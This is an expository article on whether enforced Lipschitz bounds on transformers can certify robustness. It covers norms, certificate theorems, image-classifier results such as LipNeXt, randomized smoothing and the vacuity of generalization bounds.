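# Whether enforced Lipschitz bounds can give meaningful guarantees about language models

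## What a Lipschitz bound is and how it is enforced on a language model

A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how sensitive a function can be to its input. A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where the double bars measure size. Move the input by some amount, and the output moves by at most L times that amount. The condition carries the name of Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who wrote down an early version of it in 1864 in a study of Fourier series, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Machine-learning researchers took it up in the 2010s, after they found that a change too faint to see could flip the output of many trained image classifiers. Its use on language models is more recent. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained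 transformers (the network design behind today's language models) of up to 145 million parameters while holding such a limit in force at every training step, with bounds that ran from below 2 to 10^264. Whether a number like that guarantees anything about the text a model writes is in dispute, and a good part of the dispute turns on exact definitions.

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which the inequality holds. The function tanh has constant 1 because its slope never exceeds 1, while the exponential function has no constant because its slope grows without limit. Any number above the constant is also a valid bound, but a weaker one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) notes that computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, even for plain fully connected networks. In practice, people compute an upper bound and accept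 that it may be loose.

A global bound holds for all inputs, while a local bound holds only near one input or within a stated region. The function x² has no global bound, but between −3 and 3 it has the constant 6, and at x = 1 its local constant is 2. The worst case over a region can be a poor guide to typical inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, measured local constants inside BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. The constant grew roughly as the fourth root of n on real text of n tokens, but as the square root of n on inputs they built to make it as large as possible.

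### Norms, and how bounds combine

A Lipschitz bound depends on the norms used to measure the size of changes in the input and output. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), treated as a one-layer network, sends the vector (1, 1), of Euclidean length 1.41, to (3, 9), of length 9.49. This is a stretch of √45 ≈ 6.71, the largest in any direction. W sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), a stretch of only √5 ≈ 2.24. These two factors are the singular values of W. The larger one is its spectral norm, which is the Lipschitz constant of a matrix when Euclidean length measures both input and output. If the largest absolute entry measures both instead, the Lipschitz constant of the same matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, 4 + 5 = 9.

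Work on language models often uses the RMS norm, the root mean square of a vector's entries. A vector of 256 ones has Euclidean length 16 but RMS norm 1, so the RMS norm does not grow with the width of the network. For a whole sequence, Newhouse and colleagues use the max-token RMS norm, which is the largest RMS norm over all token positions. If each of 100 tokens shifts by 0.1 in RMS norm, the total change is 0.1, the same as if only one token had shifted. In Euclidean length, the change to all 100 tokens would be ten times as large as the change to one. A Lipschitz bound of 10 therefore means different things in different norms, and comparing constants across papers tells us little unless we check which norms they use.

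Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove a product rule and a sum rule for combining the bounds of single layers in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Suppose f has bound A and g has bound B. Feeding the output of f into g gives a function with bound A·B, because f stretches a change by at most a factor of A and g then stretches the result by at most a factor of B. Adding the outputs of f and g gives a function with bound A + B, by the triangle inequality. By the product rule, ten layers have the bound 2^10 = 1,024 if each layer's matrix has spectral norm 2 and the activation functions between them, such as ReLU, have Lipschitz constant 1.

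The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be larger than the true constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. The product is larger because it covers the worst case, where the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. In this example, the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches.

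### From a bound to a certificate

The hope for guarantees comes from a short theorem. Let F be a network that gives a score to each possible answer, let L be a Lipschitz bound on F in Euclidean norms, and let m be the margin at an input x, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Then no change to x smaller than m/(√2·L) can alter which answer has the highest score. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the theorem in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

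To prove this, let δ be a change to the input and Δ the resulting change in the vector of scores, so that ‖Δ‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖. The winner's lead over any rival changes by the difference between two entries of Δ. That difference is at most √2·‖Δ‖ in size, and it is largest when Δ lowers the winner's score and raises the rival's by equal amounts, leaving the other scores unchanged. The lead starts at m or more, so it stays positive as long as √2·L·‖δ‖ < m.

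Suppose a model must fill in the capital of France, and it scores Paris 7.0, Lyon 4.0 and Rome 2.5. The margin is 3. With L = 10, the certified radius is 3/14.14 ≈ 0.21. At that distance the score vector can move by 2.1, just enough to lower Paris by 1.5 and raise Lyon by 1.5, tying them at 5.5. With L = 1,000, the radius shrinks to 0.002. Dividing all the scores by 10 would cut L from 10 to 1, but it would also cut the margin to 0.3, leaving the radius unchanged. The radius depends only on the ratio of margin to bound, so a small L does not by itself imply a large radius. For this reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong answer during training, so that the network needs a large enough margin to certify a chosen radius c. They also warn that if c is very large, the best network is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless.

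A certificate establishes that a decision is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if the model were confidently wrong at x, the same theorem would prove that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The usual measure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

The factor √2 is specific to Euclidean norms. If the largest-entry norm is used for both inputs and scores, the factor becomes 2. With the RMS norm on the scores, it is much larger, because a change of RMS norm 1 across a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can fall almost entirely on two of them. The divisor in the theorem is then L·√(2 × 50,000), or about 316·L, so a margin of 3 and a bound of 10 certify a radius of 0.00095, for embeddings whose own RMS norm is 1. Much of that loss can be avoided with a second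 proposition in the paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues, which bounds the network only up to its last matrix and then uses the distance between the two rows of that matrix that produce the competing scores. For most pairs of tokens, this distance is far below the worst case for the whole matrix.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In an attention layer, each position receives a weighted average of vectors computed from itself and the positions before it. In a feed-forward layer, two matrices with a nonlinear function between them transform each position separately. A residual connection adds the input of each of these layers to its output. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in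 the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

A Lipschitz bound on a language model limits how much the logits can change for a given change in the input embeddings, within a single forward pass. Users change tokens rather than embeddings, so even a single substitution (an edit distance of one) moves the input by the full distance between two embeddings. The bound also does not cover sampling tokens from the logits.

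Residual connections alone can make a bound too large to be useful. By the sum rule, x + layer(x) has bound 1 + L when the layer has bound L. If every layer has bound 1, each connection doubles the total, and 24 of them give 2^24, about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues therefore use a weighted average. With N residual connections, each outputs (1 − 1/N) times its input plus 1/N times the layer's output. If every layer has bound 1, so does each average, and the total bound stays at 1 at any depth. They took this method from *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024), which builds networks from modules that each have a stated sensitivity to their input.

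### Why attention has no global bound

Attention is harder to bound. In the standard version, each token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, all linear functions of its current vector. Token i gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q_i·k_j/√d), where d is the dimension of the queries and keys, and token i's output is the weighted average of the values. The inputs affect both the values and the weights that multiply them, and the weights depend on a product of two inputs. Kim and colleagues proved that this function has no global Lipschitz bound in any of the usual vector norms.

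Kim and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. If token i is 0, all its dot products are 0, so it weights every token equally and its output is their plain average. If token i moves slightly away from 0, the attention weights shift toward tokens on one side, and the output changes faster the further apart the tokens are. Kim and colleagues show that the output's rate of change at 0 is a·Var + 1/N, where Var is the variance of the N tokens and a is a fixed number that depends on the model's weights. With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s, the rate is 1 for s = 1, about 67 for s = 10, and about 6,667 for s = 100. The rate has no upper bound because s can be arbitrarily large.

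One solution is to change the attention formula. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and used the same matrix for queries and keys. This gives a global bound that grows with sequence length N like log N in the largest-entry norm and at most like √N·log N in the Euclidean norm. Quality changed little on their test, character-level modelling of newspaper text with a fixed learning rate. The best loss was 1.017 for standard attention and 1.008 for the new kind. When they also divided each attention layer by its own bound, to cap its constant at 1, the best loss was 1.029, and reaching it took 16 layers where standard attention had needed 8. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) redesigns the layer so that it moves each token a short step downhill on a convex function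 that the other tokens determine. A short enough step never pushes two points further apart, so for a fixed context the layer has bound 1 in the token it updates. How short the step must be depends on how large the inputs can get, so the design still needs bounded inputs. Its bound with respect to the context is finite but depends on the input region and the depth.

The other solution is to keep the dot product and bound the activations, the vectors that enter attention. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this restriction as harmless because a model has finitely many possible inputs. A smooth function on a bounded, closed region always has some Lipschitz constant there, but as Kim and colleagues stress, knowing that a constant exists does not help if it is enormous. For n token vectors of length at most R, Castin and colleagues derived the bound √3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n+1)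 + n), where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. With both norms equal to 1 and n equal to 1,000, the bound is about 122 for R = 1 and about 11,000 for R = 10.

Ordinary transformers already bound the vectors that enter attention, using a step called layer normalization that rescales each token's vector to a standard size. But this step divides by the spread of the vector's entries, so it magnifies small differences when the entries are nearly equal. Without a small constant ε in the denominator, the magnification would have no bound. With ε at one millionth, each normalization layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to about 1,000.

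Newhouse and colleagues remove layer normalization and constrain the weights to bound the activations instead. They cap every embedding at RMS norm 1 and divide attention's dot products by d instead of √d. Two aligned vectors of RMS norm 1 have a dot product of d, so the scores stay at or below 1. Attention then has the bound max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) in max-token RMS norm, where the change in input is the sum of the changes in q, k and v. The bound is 1 if all three have norm 1 and 100 if all three have norm 10. To bound a full model, they first use the norms of the weight matrices to compute a ceiling on the activations at each layer, then apply the product and sum rules using those ceilings. The total stays small if every matrix has norm at most 1, because no activation then exceeds norm 1. With a cap of 2, two matrices in a row can quadruple the activations, and the bound of the next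 attention layer grows with the square of the activations entering it.

The guarantee depends on this calculation, which can contain mistakes. The published formula for a feed-forward layer divides by 1.1289 to account for the activation function, but that function has already been rescaled to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the formula appears to apply the same correction twice. With every matrix capped at 1 and 24 residual connections, this error would make the final bound about 6 percent too low.

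### Holding the weights under a cap

Calculating the bound requires knowing the norms of the weight matrices, but training changes the weights at every step to lower the loss. Adding a penalty for large norms to the loss discourages them but doesn't enforce a cap. A cap can be enforced by computing each matrix from free parameters with a formula whose result always obeys it. Newhouse and colleagues mostly correct the matrices directly, after each step. Spectral normalization estimates the largest singular value and scales the whole matrix down. For the matrix W above and a cap of 3, this turns singular values of 6.71 and 2.24 into 3 and 1. Singular-value capping reduces only the values above the cap, giving 3 and 2.24. Computing singular values exactly at every step is slow, so the capping methods apply a polynomial to the matrix that approximately caps all its singular values at once.

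Whether weight decay strictly caps a matrix's spectral norm depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With the optimizer Muon, the spectral norm of each update never exceeds the learning rate η, provided Muon's internal approximation does not overshoot. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction λη at each step, then caps the norm at 1/λ, because at that norm the shrinkage cancels the largest possible update. With λ = 0.1, no matrix that starts below norm 10 can rise above it. The more common optimizer AdamW does not limit its updates in this way, and Newhouse and colleagues do not prove a cap for it.

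A matrix can also exceed the cap set in the code, because the code usually only estimates its spectral norm. The usual method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true value from below. For W, starting from (1, 0), the estimate is 5.00 on the first round and 6.67 on the second, while the true value is 6.71. Dividing by an estimate that is too small leaves the matrix too large. Newhouse and colleagues, who ran two rounds per step, report that their normalized matrices exceeded the cap by around 10 percent. If twenty matrices in a row each exceeded the cap by 10 percent, a plain product bound would grow by a factor of 6.7. A certificate therefore has to use upper bounds on the norms in the finished model, not the cap in the settings file.

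For the same reason, a bound enforced only at initialization does not carry over to the trained network, because training changes the weights. LipsFormer, a 2023 transformer design by Qi and colleagues, replaces each component with a Lipschitz version and normalizes the weight matrices at initialization, but does not constrain them during training. Newhouse and colleagues trained a version of it on internet text and calculated a bound of about 10^130 from the final weights.

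## The case that enforced bounds give real guarantees

The case for enforced bounds starts from how other defences against adversarial attacks tend to fail. Researchers show that a defence withstands the known attacks, and then a better attack breaks it. Tsuzuku and colleagues give the example of ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Soon after it announced its accepted papers, other researchers showed that many of the defences in them were inadequate.

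A Lipschitz certificate covers every change within the certified radius, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Certification also takes little compute. The bound depends only on the final weights, so one calculation serves for every input. Certifying an input then requires only the margin, which the model already produces in a single forward pass.

The main alternatives lack one or the other of these advantages. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. The search may not find the worst change, so the training loss is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues explain. The network may become very hard to fool, but the training doesn't prove that it resists every change within any particular distance.

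An exact verifier takes a trained network, an input and a radius, and proves whether any change to the input within that radius alters the answer. This can take a lot of computation. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 1,000 of them has up to 2^1000 on-off patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Faster verifiers solve a relaxed version of the problem, so they sometimes fail to prove true statements.

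### How certificates for images became useful

Most of the evidence for this position comes from image classification, where the first certificates were tiny. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the usual way and found a median certified radius of 0.012, enough to cover a change of one brightness level in several pixels. When they trained the same architecture with their margin-aware loss, the median rose to 1.02. This guaranteed distance is slightly larger than 0.97, the median size of the attacks that fooled the ordinarily trained network.

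The loss increased the margins and also made the bound more accurate. The calculated bound was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find in the ordinary network, but 1.4 times the steepest they could find in the network trained with their loss. The gains were smaller on a 16-layer network for reading house numbers. Its median certified radius was 0.029, and raising that above 0.08 reduced accuracy to 86 percent, compared with about 98 percent for ordinary training.

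*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the certificate into the network's output by adding a class that means "not certified". If class j has the highest score, the extra class's score is the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all rivals i, where y_i is the rival's score, ε is the required radius, and K_i and K_j are Lipschitz bounds on the two scores. Suppose the top two scores are 7 and 4 and both bounds are 5. At a radius of 0.2, the extra class scores 4 + 10 × 0.2 = 6, which is below 7, so the network gives a certified answer. At 0.4, the extra class scores 8, which is above 7, so the network abstains. Training treats the extra class as always wrong, so an ordinary loss function pushes the network toward answers that are both correct and certified.

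They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at the usual radius of 36/255. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, this distance allows a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value, or of about two thirds of a level in each of the image's 3,072 values. The calculated bound was about 12 million for an ordinary network and 15.8 for theirs. A search for steep slopes showed that their network's true constant was at least 11.0. The network classified 58.4 percent of test images correctly with a certificate, against 51.3 percent for the best earlier deterministic method. Ordinary accuracy fell from 85.7 to 77.0 percent.

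Leino and colleagues proved that a global bound need not certify fewer points than local bounds, even though the steepest region anywhere determines the radius everywhere. For any finite set of points that one classifier certifies using local bounds, a second classifier gives the same answers on those points and certifies all of them with a global bound. The second classifier's score rises at a constant rate with distance from the boundary between classes, so no region is steeper than it has to be. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training will find such a classifier, or that the layer-by-layer calculation will give a tight bound for it.

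### Scaling to billions of parameters

For years the approach seemed to work only on small networks. Most had 32 million parameters or fewer, and the gains from making them larger soon levelled off. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters.

The weight matrices in LipNeXt are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. They therefore add none of the slack that the product rule usually brings. The whole network has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

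An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality, and earlier designs used much of their computation to restore it. Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, exp(Δ), where Δ is an antisymmetric matrix. Large models use small learning rates, so Δ is small and the first few terms of the series I + Δ + Δ²/2 + … approximate exp(Δ) well enough. The errors accumulate, so Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

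The network must also combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Attention would do this, but its Lipschitz constant is hard to bound. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the channel and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

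The results below are percentages of test images. "Clean" is ordinary accuracy, and the columns to its right give certified robust accuracy at each radius.

| Test set | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
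| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, model trained for the small radius | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, model trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The ImageNet rows matter most, because critics had cited that 1,000-class dataset as the place where Lipschitz networks fail. At radius 1, LipNeXt certified 8 points more than the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison, which certified 14.2 percent. At radius 36/255, it gained 3.6 points over the best earlier model trained on the same images, but only 0.5 over one that also used generated images and had 86 million parameters. Training for a larger radius still lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the model trained for radius 1 scores 16 points below the one trained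 for 36/255.

Hu and colleagues found that widening a network steadily raised its certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, they kept the depth at 32 layers and doubled the number of parameters four times, from 64 million to one billion. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9 percent to 24.5, 26.2, 28.2 and 30.0, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth at a fixed width helped less. Going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4 to 26.9 percent, and 128 layers gave 26.8.

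Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size needs twice as much new data as the last.

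These figures assume that the software computes its certificates correctly. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but programs round their results. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a formally verified certifier and found exploitable errors in the original code for the method of Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42 percent of a handwritten-digit test set at a radius within which adversarial examples were abundant. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, which is fast but makes its bound of exactly 1 depend on rounding throughout the network.

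### Two networks under attack

Newhouse and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of weight constraint they applied to transformers. They trained two fully connected networks that each classify about 45 percent of unaltered images correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8, both in RMS norms. They then attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with perturbations of increasing size.

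The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under large perturbations, and attacks had to change an image more to fool it. It started with lower confidence than the other network, but the average probability it gave to the correct class fell slowly as the attacks grew, while the other network's fell sharply.

This experiment measures empirical robustness, not certified robustness. It shows how the networks fared against the attacks Newhouse and colleagues ran, but stronger attacks could do more damage to both. The networks also differ in more than their bounds, since one was trained with the Muon optimizer and the other with AdamW.

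The smaller bound is still low enough to support useful certificates. With 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, converting from RMS to Euclidean norms multiplies a bound by √(10/3,072), or about 0.057, so the two bounds become roughly 0.87 and 435. A margin of 1 would certify a radius of 0.82 in the first network and 0.0016 in the second, in the units of the network's input.

### Smoothing a network that has no useful bound

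Lipschitz bounds can also give guarantees for networks with unconstrained weights. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. Brau and colleagues point out that this procedure itself imposes a Lipschitz bound.

Let p(x) be the probability that the network gives a particular answer on x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. After a small change to x, the distribution of noisy inputs overlaps almost entirely with the old one, so p(x) changes slowly even if the network is erratic. The inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Ψ⁻¹, converts this probability into a number of standard deviations, turning 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. The function Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz bound 1/σ for any network.

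The certificate then follows from the margin, as before. If the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, the gap between their converted values can shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ, which gives the radius

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Raising σ scales up the radius, but the added noise makes the input harder to classify and so lowers p_A.

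The drawback is that nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the program has to estimate them by sampling. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau et al., 2024) puts the number of runs at up to 100,000 for a single input. If the true probability of an answer is p, then n runs will all give that answer with probability pⁿ. So when n runs agree, we can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous runs certify a radius of 0.75, and 100,000 certify 1.9.

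Smoothing's guarantee is also probabilistic. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1 percent, but consider even that too high for security-critical uses. In the tests by Leino and colleagues, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took more than ten hours with smoothing and 0.4 seconds with their own network. However, smoothing certified 64.2 percent of the images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 58.4 percent for their network.

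*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) has since made certification by smoothing nearly ten times faster, by replacing part of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks together as the current leading methods against Euclidean perturbations, and mentions a hybrid of the two by Delattre and colleagues.

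### What this suggests for language models

The optimistic argument about language models is an analogy with this history. Early bounds on image classifiers were also far too weak to use. Researchers then changed the loss, the layers and the optimizer, and much of the gap closed. On this view, the bound of 10^264 on Newhouse and colleagues' largest transformer reflects a first attempt. They suggest that tighter calculations or a different architecture could improve it.

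Newhouse and colleagues also report an encouraging result on text. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare, one character at a time, reached a loss of 1.29 with a Lipschitz bound below 2. A larger public baseline without a bound reached 1.47, although they warn that its settings may not have been well chosen. The experiment at least shows that a transformer can learn something about text under a tight bound. They see uses in control, privacy and safety protocols such as debate if the same becomes possible at scale.

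The analogy is weaker because LipNeXt succeeded partly by leaving out attention. Its shifts move information between positions in the same way for every image, while attention lets a language model select the earlier tokens that matter for the current one. Certified text classifiers exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. The bound would also have to fall much further. On CIFAR-10, better training lowered it from 12 million to 15.8, almost six orders of magnitude. A comparable bound for the largest transformer would require a reduction of more than 260 orders of magnitude.

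## The case that the bounds are vacuous at useful scale

A sceptic can accept every theorem about Lipschitz bounds and still argue that the bounds are vacuous, meaning that they are true but rule out only what was already impossible. A bound on a language model can be vacuous for three separate reasons, and making the Lipschitz constant smaller fixes only two of them.

### Three tests of vacuity

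A bound is vacuous if it permits a larger change than the output could undergo. Suppose a network's logits have a Lipschitz bound of 100 in Euclidean norms. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the probabilities have a bound of 50. This bound permits an input change of 0.1 to move the vector of probabilities by up to 5, yet no two such vectors are more than √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The same bound is informative for an input change of 0.01, which can move the probabilities by at most 0.5. Whether a bound is vacuous therefore depends on the size of the input change as well as on the constant. A bound of 10^264 is informative only for input changes far smaller than the smallest positive number a 32-bit floating-point format can store, which is about 10^−45.

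A bound passes the nearest-token test if its certified radius reaches at least one other text. If the radius is 0.01 and the closest different token is 0.5 away, the certificate covers only the prompt the user typed. A bound that fails the range test at a distance of 0.5 also fails this one, because no margin can exceed the range. But a bound can pass the range test and still fail this one for some predictions. Suppose swapping one token can shrink the margin by at most 3, and margins run as high as 20. The bound then certifies a prediction with a margin of 10, but not one with a margin of 2.

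Finally, a certificate may apply to a wrong answer. If the model that fills in the capital of France swapped the scores of Paris and Lyon, the same radius of 0.21 would certify Lyon. A tighter bound would enlarge the region where the model is guaranteed to answer wrongly.

The claim that the bounds are vacuous at useful scale rests on the range and nearest-token tests. Learning theorists encountered the range problem years before anyone trained a transformer with an enforced Lipschitz bound.

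### The precedent from learning theory

A generalization bound limits a network's error on new data, given its performance on the training data. Large networks pose a puzzle here because they can fit even random labels. Any theory that only counts how many labellings a network could fit must treat a network that learned something and one that memorized noise alike. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measured sensitivity instead. Up to constants and logarithms, they proved that with high probability

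test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + B·R / (γ·√n),

where n is the number of training examples, B is their typical length as vectors and γ is any positive margin. R is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is the product-rule Lipschitz bound when the activation functions have constant 1, times a correction factor for the size and number of the matrices.

The formula has to include both the margin and the product, because rescaling the scores changes both and leaves only their ratio fixed. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this kind of rescaling as the reason a bound without the normalization is invalid.

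The measure ranked learning problems well by difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth. The normalized margins also showed that handwritten digits were easier than CIFAR-10, and that CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

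Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they used the bound to compare distributions of margins "rather than using the bound to provide a single number". A rough calculation shows how large that number would be. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the comparison by Leino and colleagues had a calculated Lipschitz bound of about 12 million, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Even if the margins were as large as the image vectors, and leaving out the correction factor, the last term would be 12 million divided by the square root of 50,000, or about 54,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, and this network's was 0.143. Reducing the term to 1 would take 144 trillion training images.

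The bound is too large partly because the product rule is loose, and partly because the theorem has to hold for every network with the same norms, including those that training would never produce.

Enforcing a Lipschitz bound removes only one of the two large factors. Suppose each of eight layers has an orthogonal 512 × 512 matrix, so the product of spectral norms is 1. The correction factor sums the lengths of each matrix's rows, which gives 512 per layer, and combining the eight layers gives 512 × 8^1.5 ≈ 11,600. After dividing by 224, the bound on the error rate is still 52. Bartlett and colleagues allow a reference matrix, such as the identity, to be subtracted from each weight matrix before the row lengths are measured, but this helps only if training leaves the weights close to the reference.

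Later studies tested whether such measures at least predict which networks generalize better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a large study of candidate measures, notes that the product of spectral norms almost certainly rises with depth, and adds a version that sums the squared norms after rebalancing the layers. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) computed products of squared spectral norms and of squared Frobenius norms (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). It left them out of its results because the correlations were often negative or zero. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022), the Frobenius norm had a perfect positive correlation on handwritten digits and a perfect negative one on film reviews with shuffled labels.

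*More Than a Toy* (2022) tested a simpler measure, the norm of a fitted linear model divided by √n, and found that both its correlation with the error and its scaling with more data had the wrong sign. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) still includes both the sum and the product of spectral norms in its benchmark.

This record supports the claim that multiplying norms across layers after ordinary training yields numbers too large to use. It is weaker evidence against certificates in general than it may seem, because a measure can predict test error poorly and still give a valid radius, and the image certificates that now work use the same layer-by-layer products.

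### What the 2026 transformer bounds achieve

Transformers have the same problem. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, note that earlier bounds can contain a factor C^L, where L here is the number of layers and C depends on the layers' spectral norms and Lipschitz constants. With C = 2 and 24 layers, this factor is about 17 million. They add that the factor is harmless if C is at most 1, which strict weight caps aim for. The earlier bounds would still contain matrix norms that typically grow with the network's width.

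Their own bound relies on many trained matrices having a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones. They split each matrix into those two parts and bound them separately. An index p between 0 and 2 sets the balance. At p = 0, the bound uses the matrix's rank, the number of its non-zero singular values, and at p = 2 it uses the squared Frobenius norm. The factor C^L becomes C^(L·p/(p+2)), so in the example it falls from 17 million to 256 at p = 1 and to 1 at p = 0. The index can differ for each matrix and can be chosen after training.

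On a family of small BERT models, the main factor in the new bound grew more slowly with depth and width than the corresponding factor in an older one, but it is still large. At p = 0, it is roughly the depth times the square root of the product of rank and width, which is about 9,200 for 12 layers of width 768 and full rank. The bound would then need about 85 million training examples to fall to 1, before counting constants and logarithms. The theorem also assumes a simplified transformer that has one attention head per block and outputs a single number.

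### A prize for a proof about one pixel

Informed people can disagree widely about whether a bound is easy to get, as an exchange from 2021 shows. It took place in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of a chat held that September. A commenter offered $1,000 for a proof, in a comment that also appears in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*. Hatfield-Dodds, who had been halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification when he joined the AI company Anthropic, doubted that theorem-proving could make advanced AI safe.

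Hatfield-Dodds asked for a proof about EfficientNet, a standard image network, trained to read handwritten digits with at least 99 percent accuracy. The proof had to establish the largest possible change in the probability of any class between two images that differ only in the least significant bit of one pixel. It was due before 2023 and could not involve running the model or any equivalent computation. Entrants could train their own network or set its weights by hand. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would manage this by 2025, or anything loosely equivalent for a model comparable to GPT-3 by 2040.

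Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the prize required the exact maximum, and Hatfield-Dodds said he would pay half for a non-trivial bound. One commenter thought a bound was easy to get, because image models are Lipschitz. You can ignore the ReLUs and multiply the norms of the weight matrices. EfficientNet uses a smoother activation function whose slope reaches about 1.1, which adds only a modest factor per layer.

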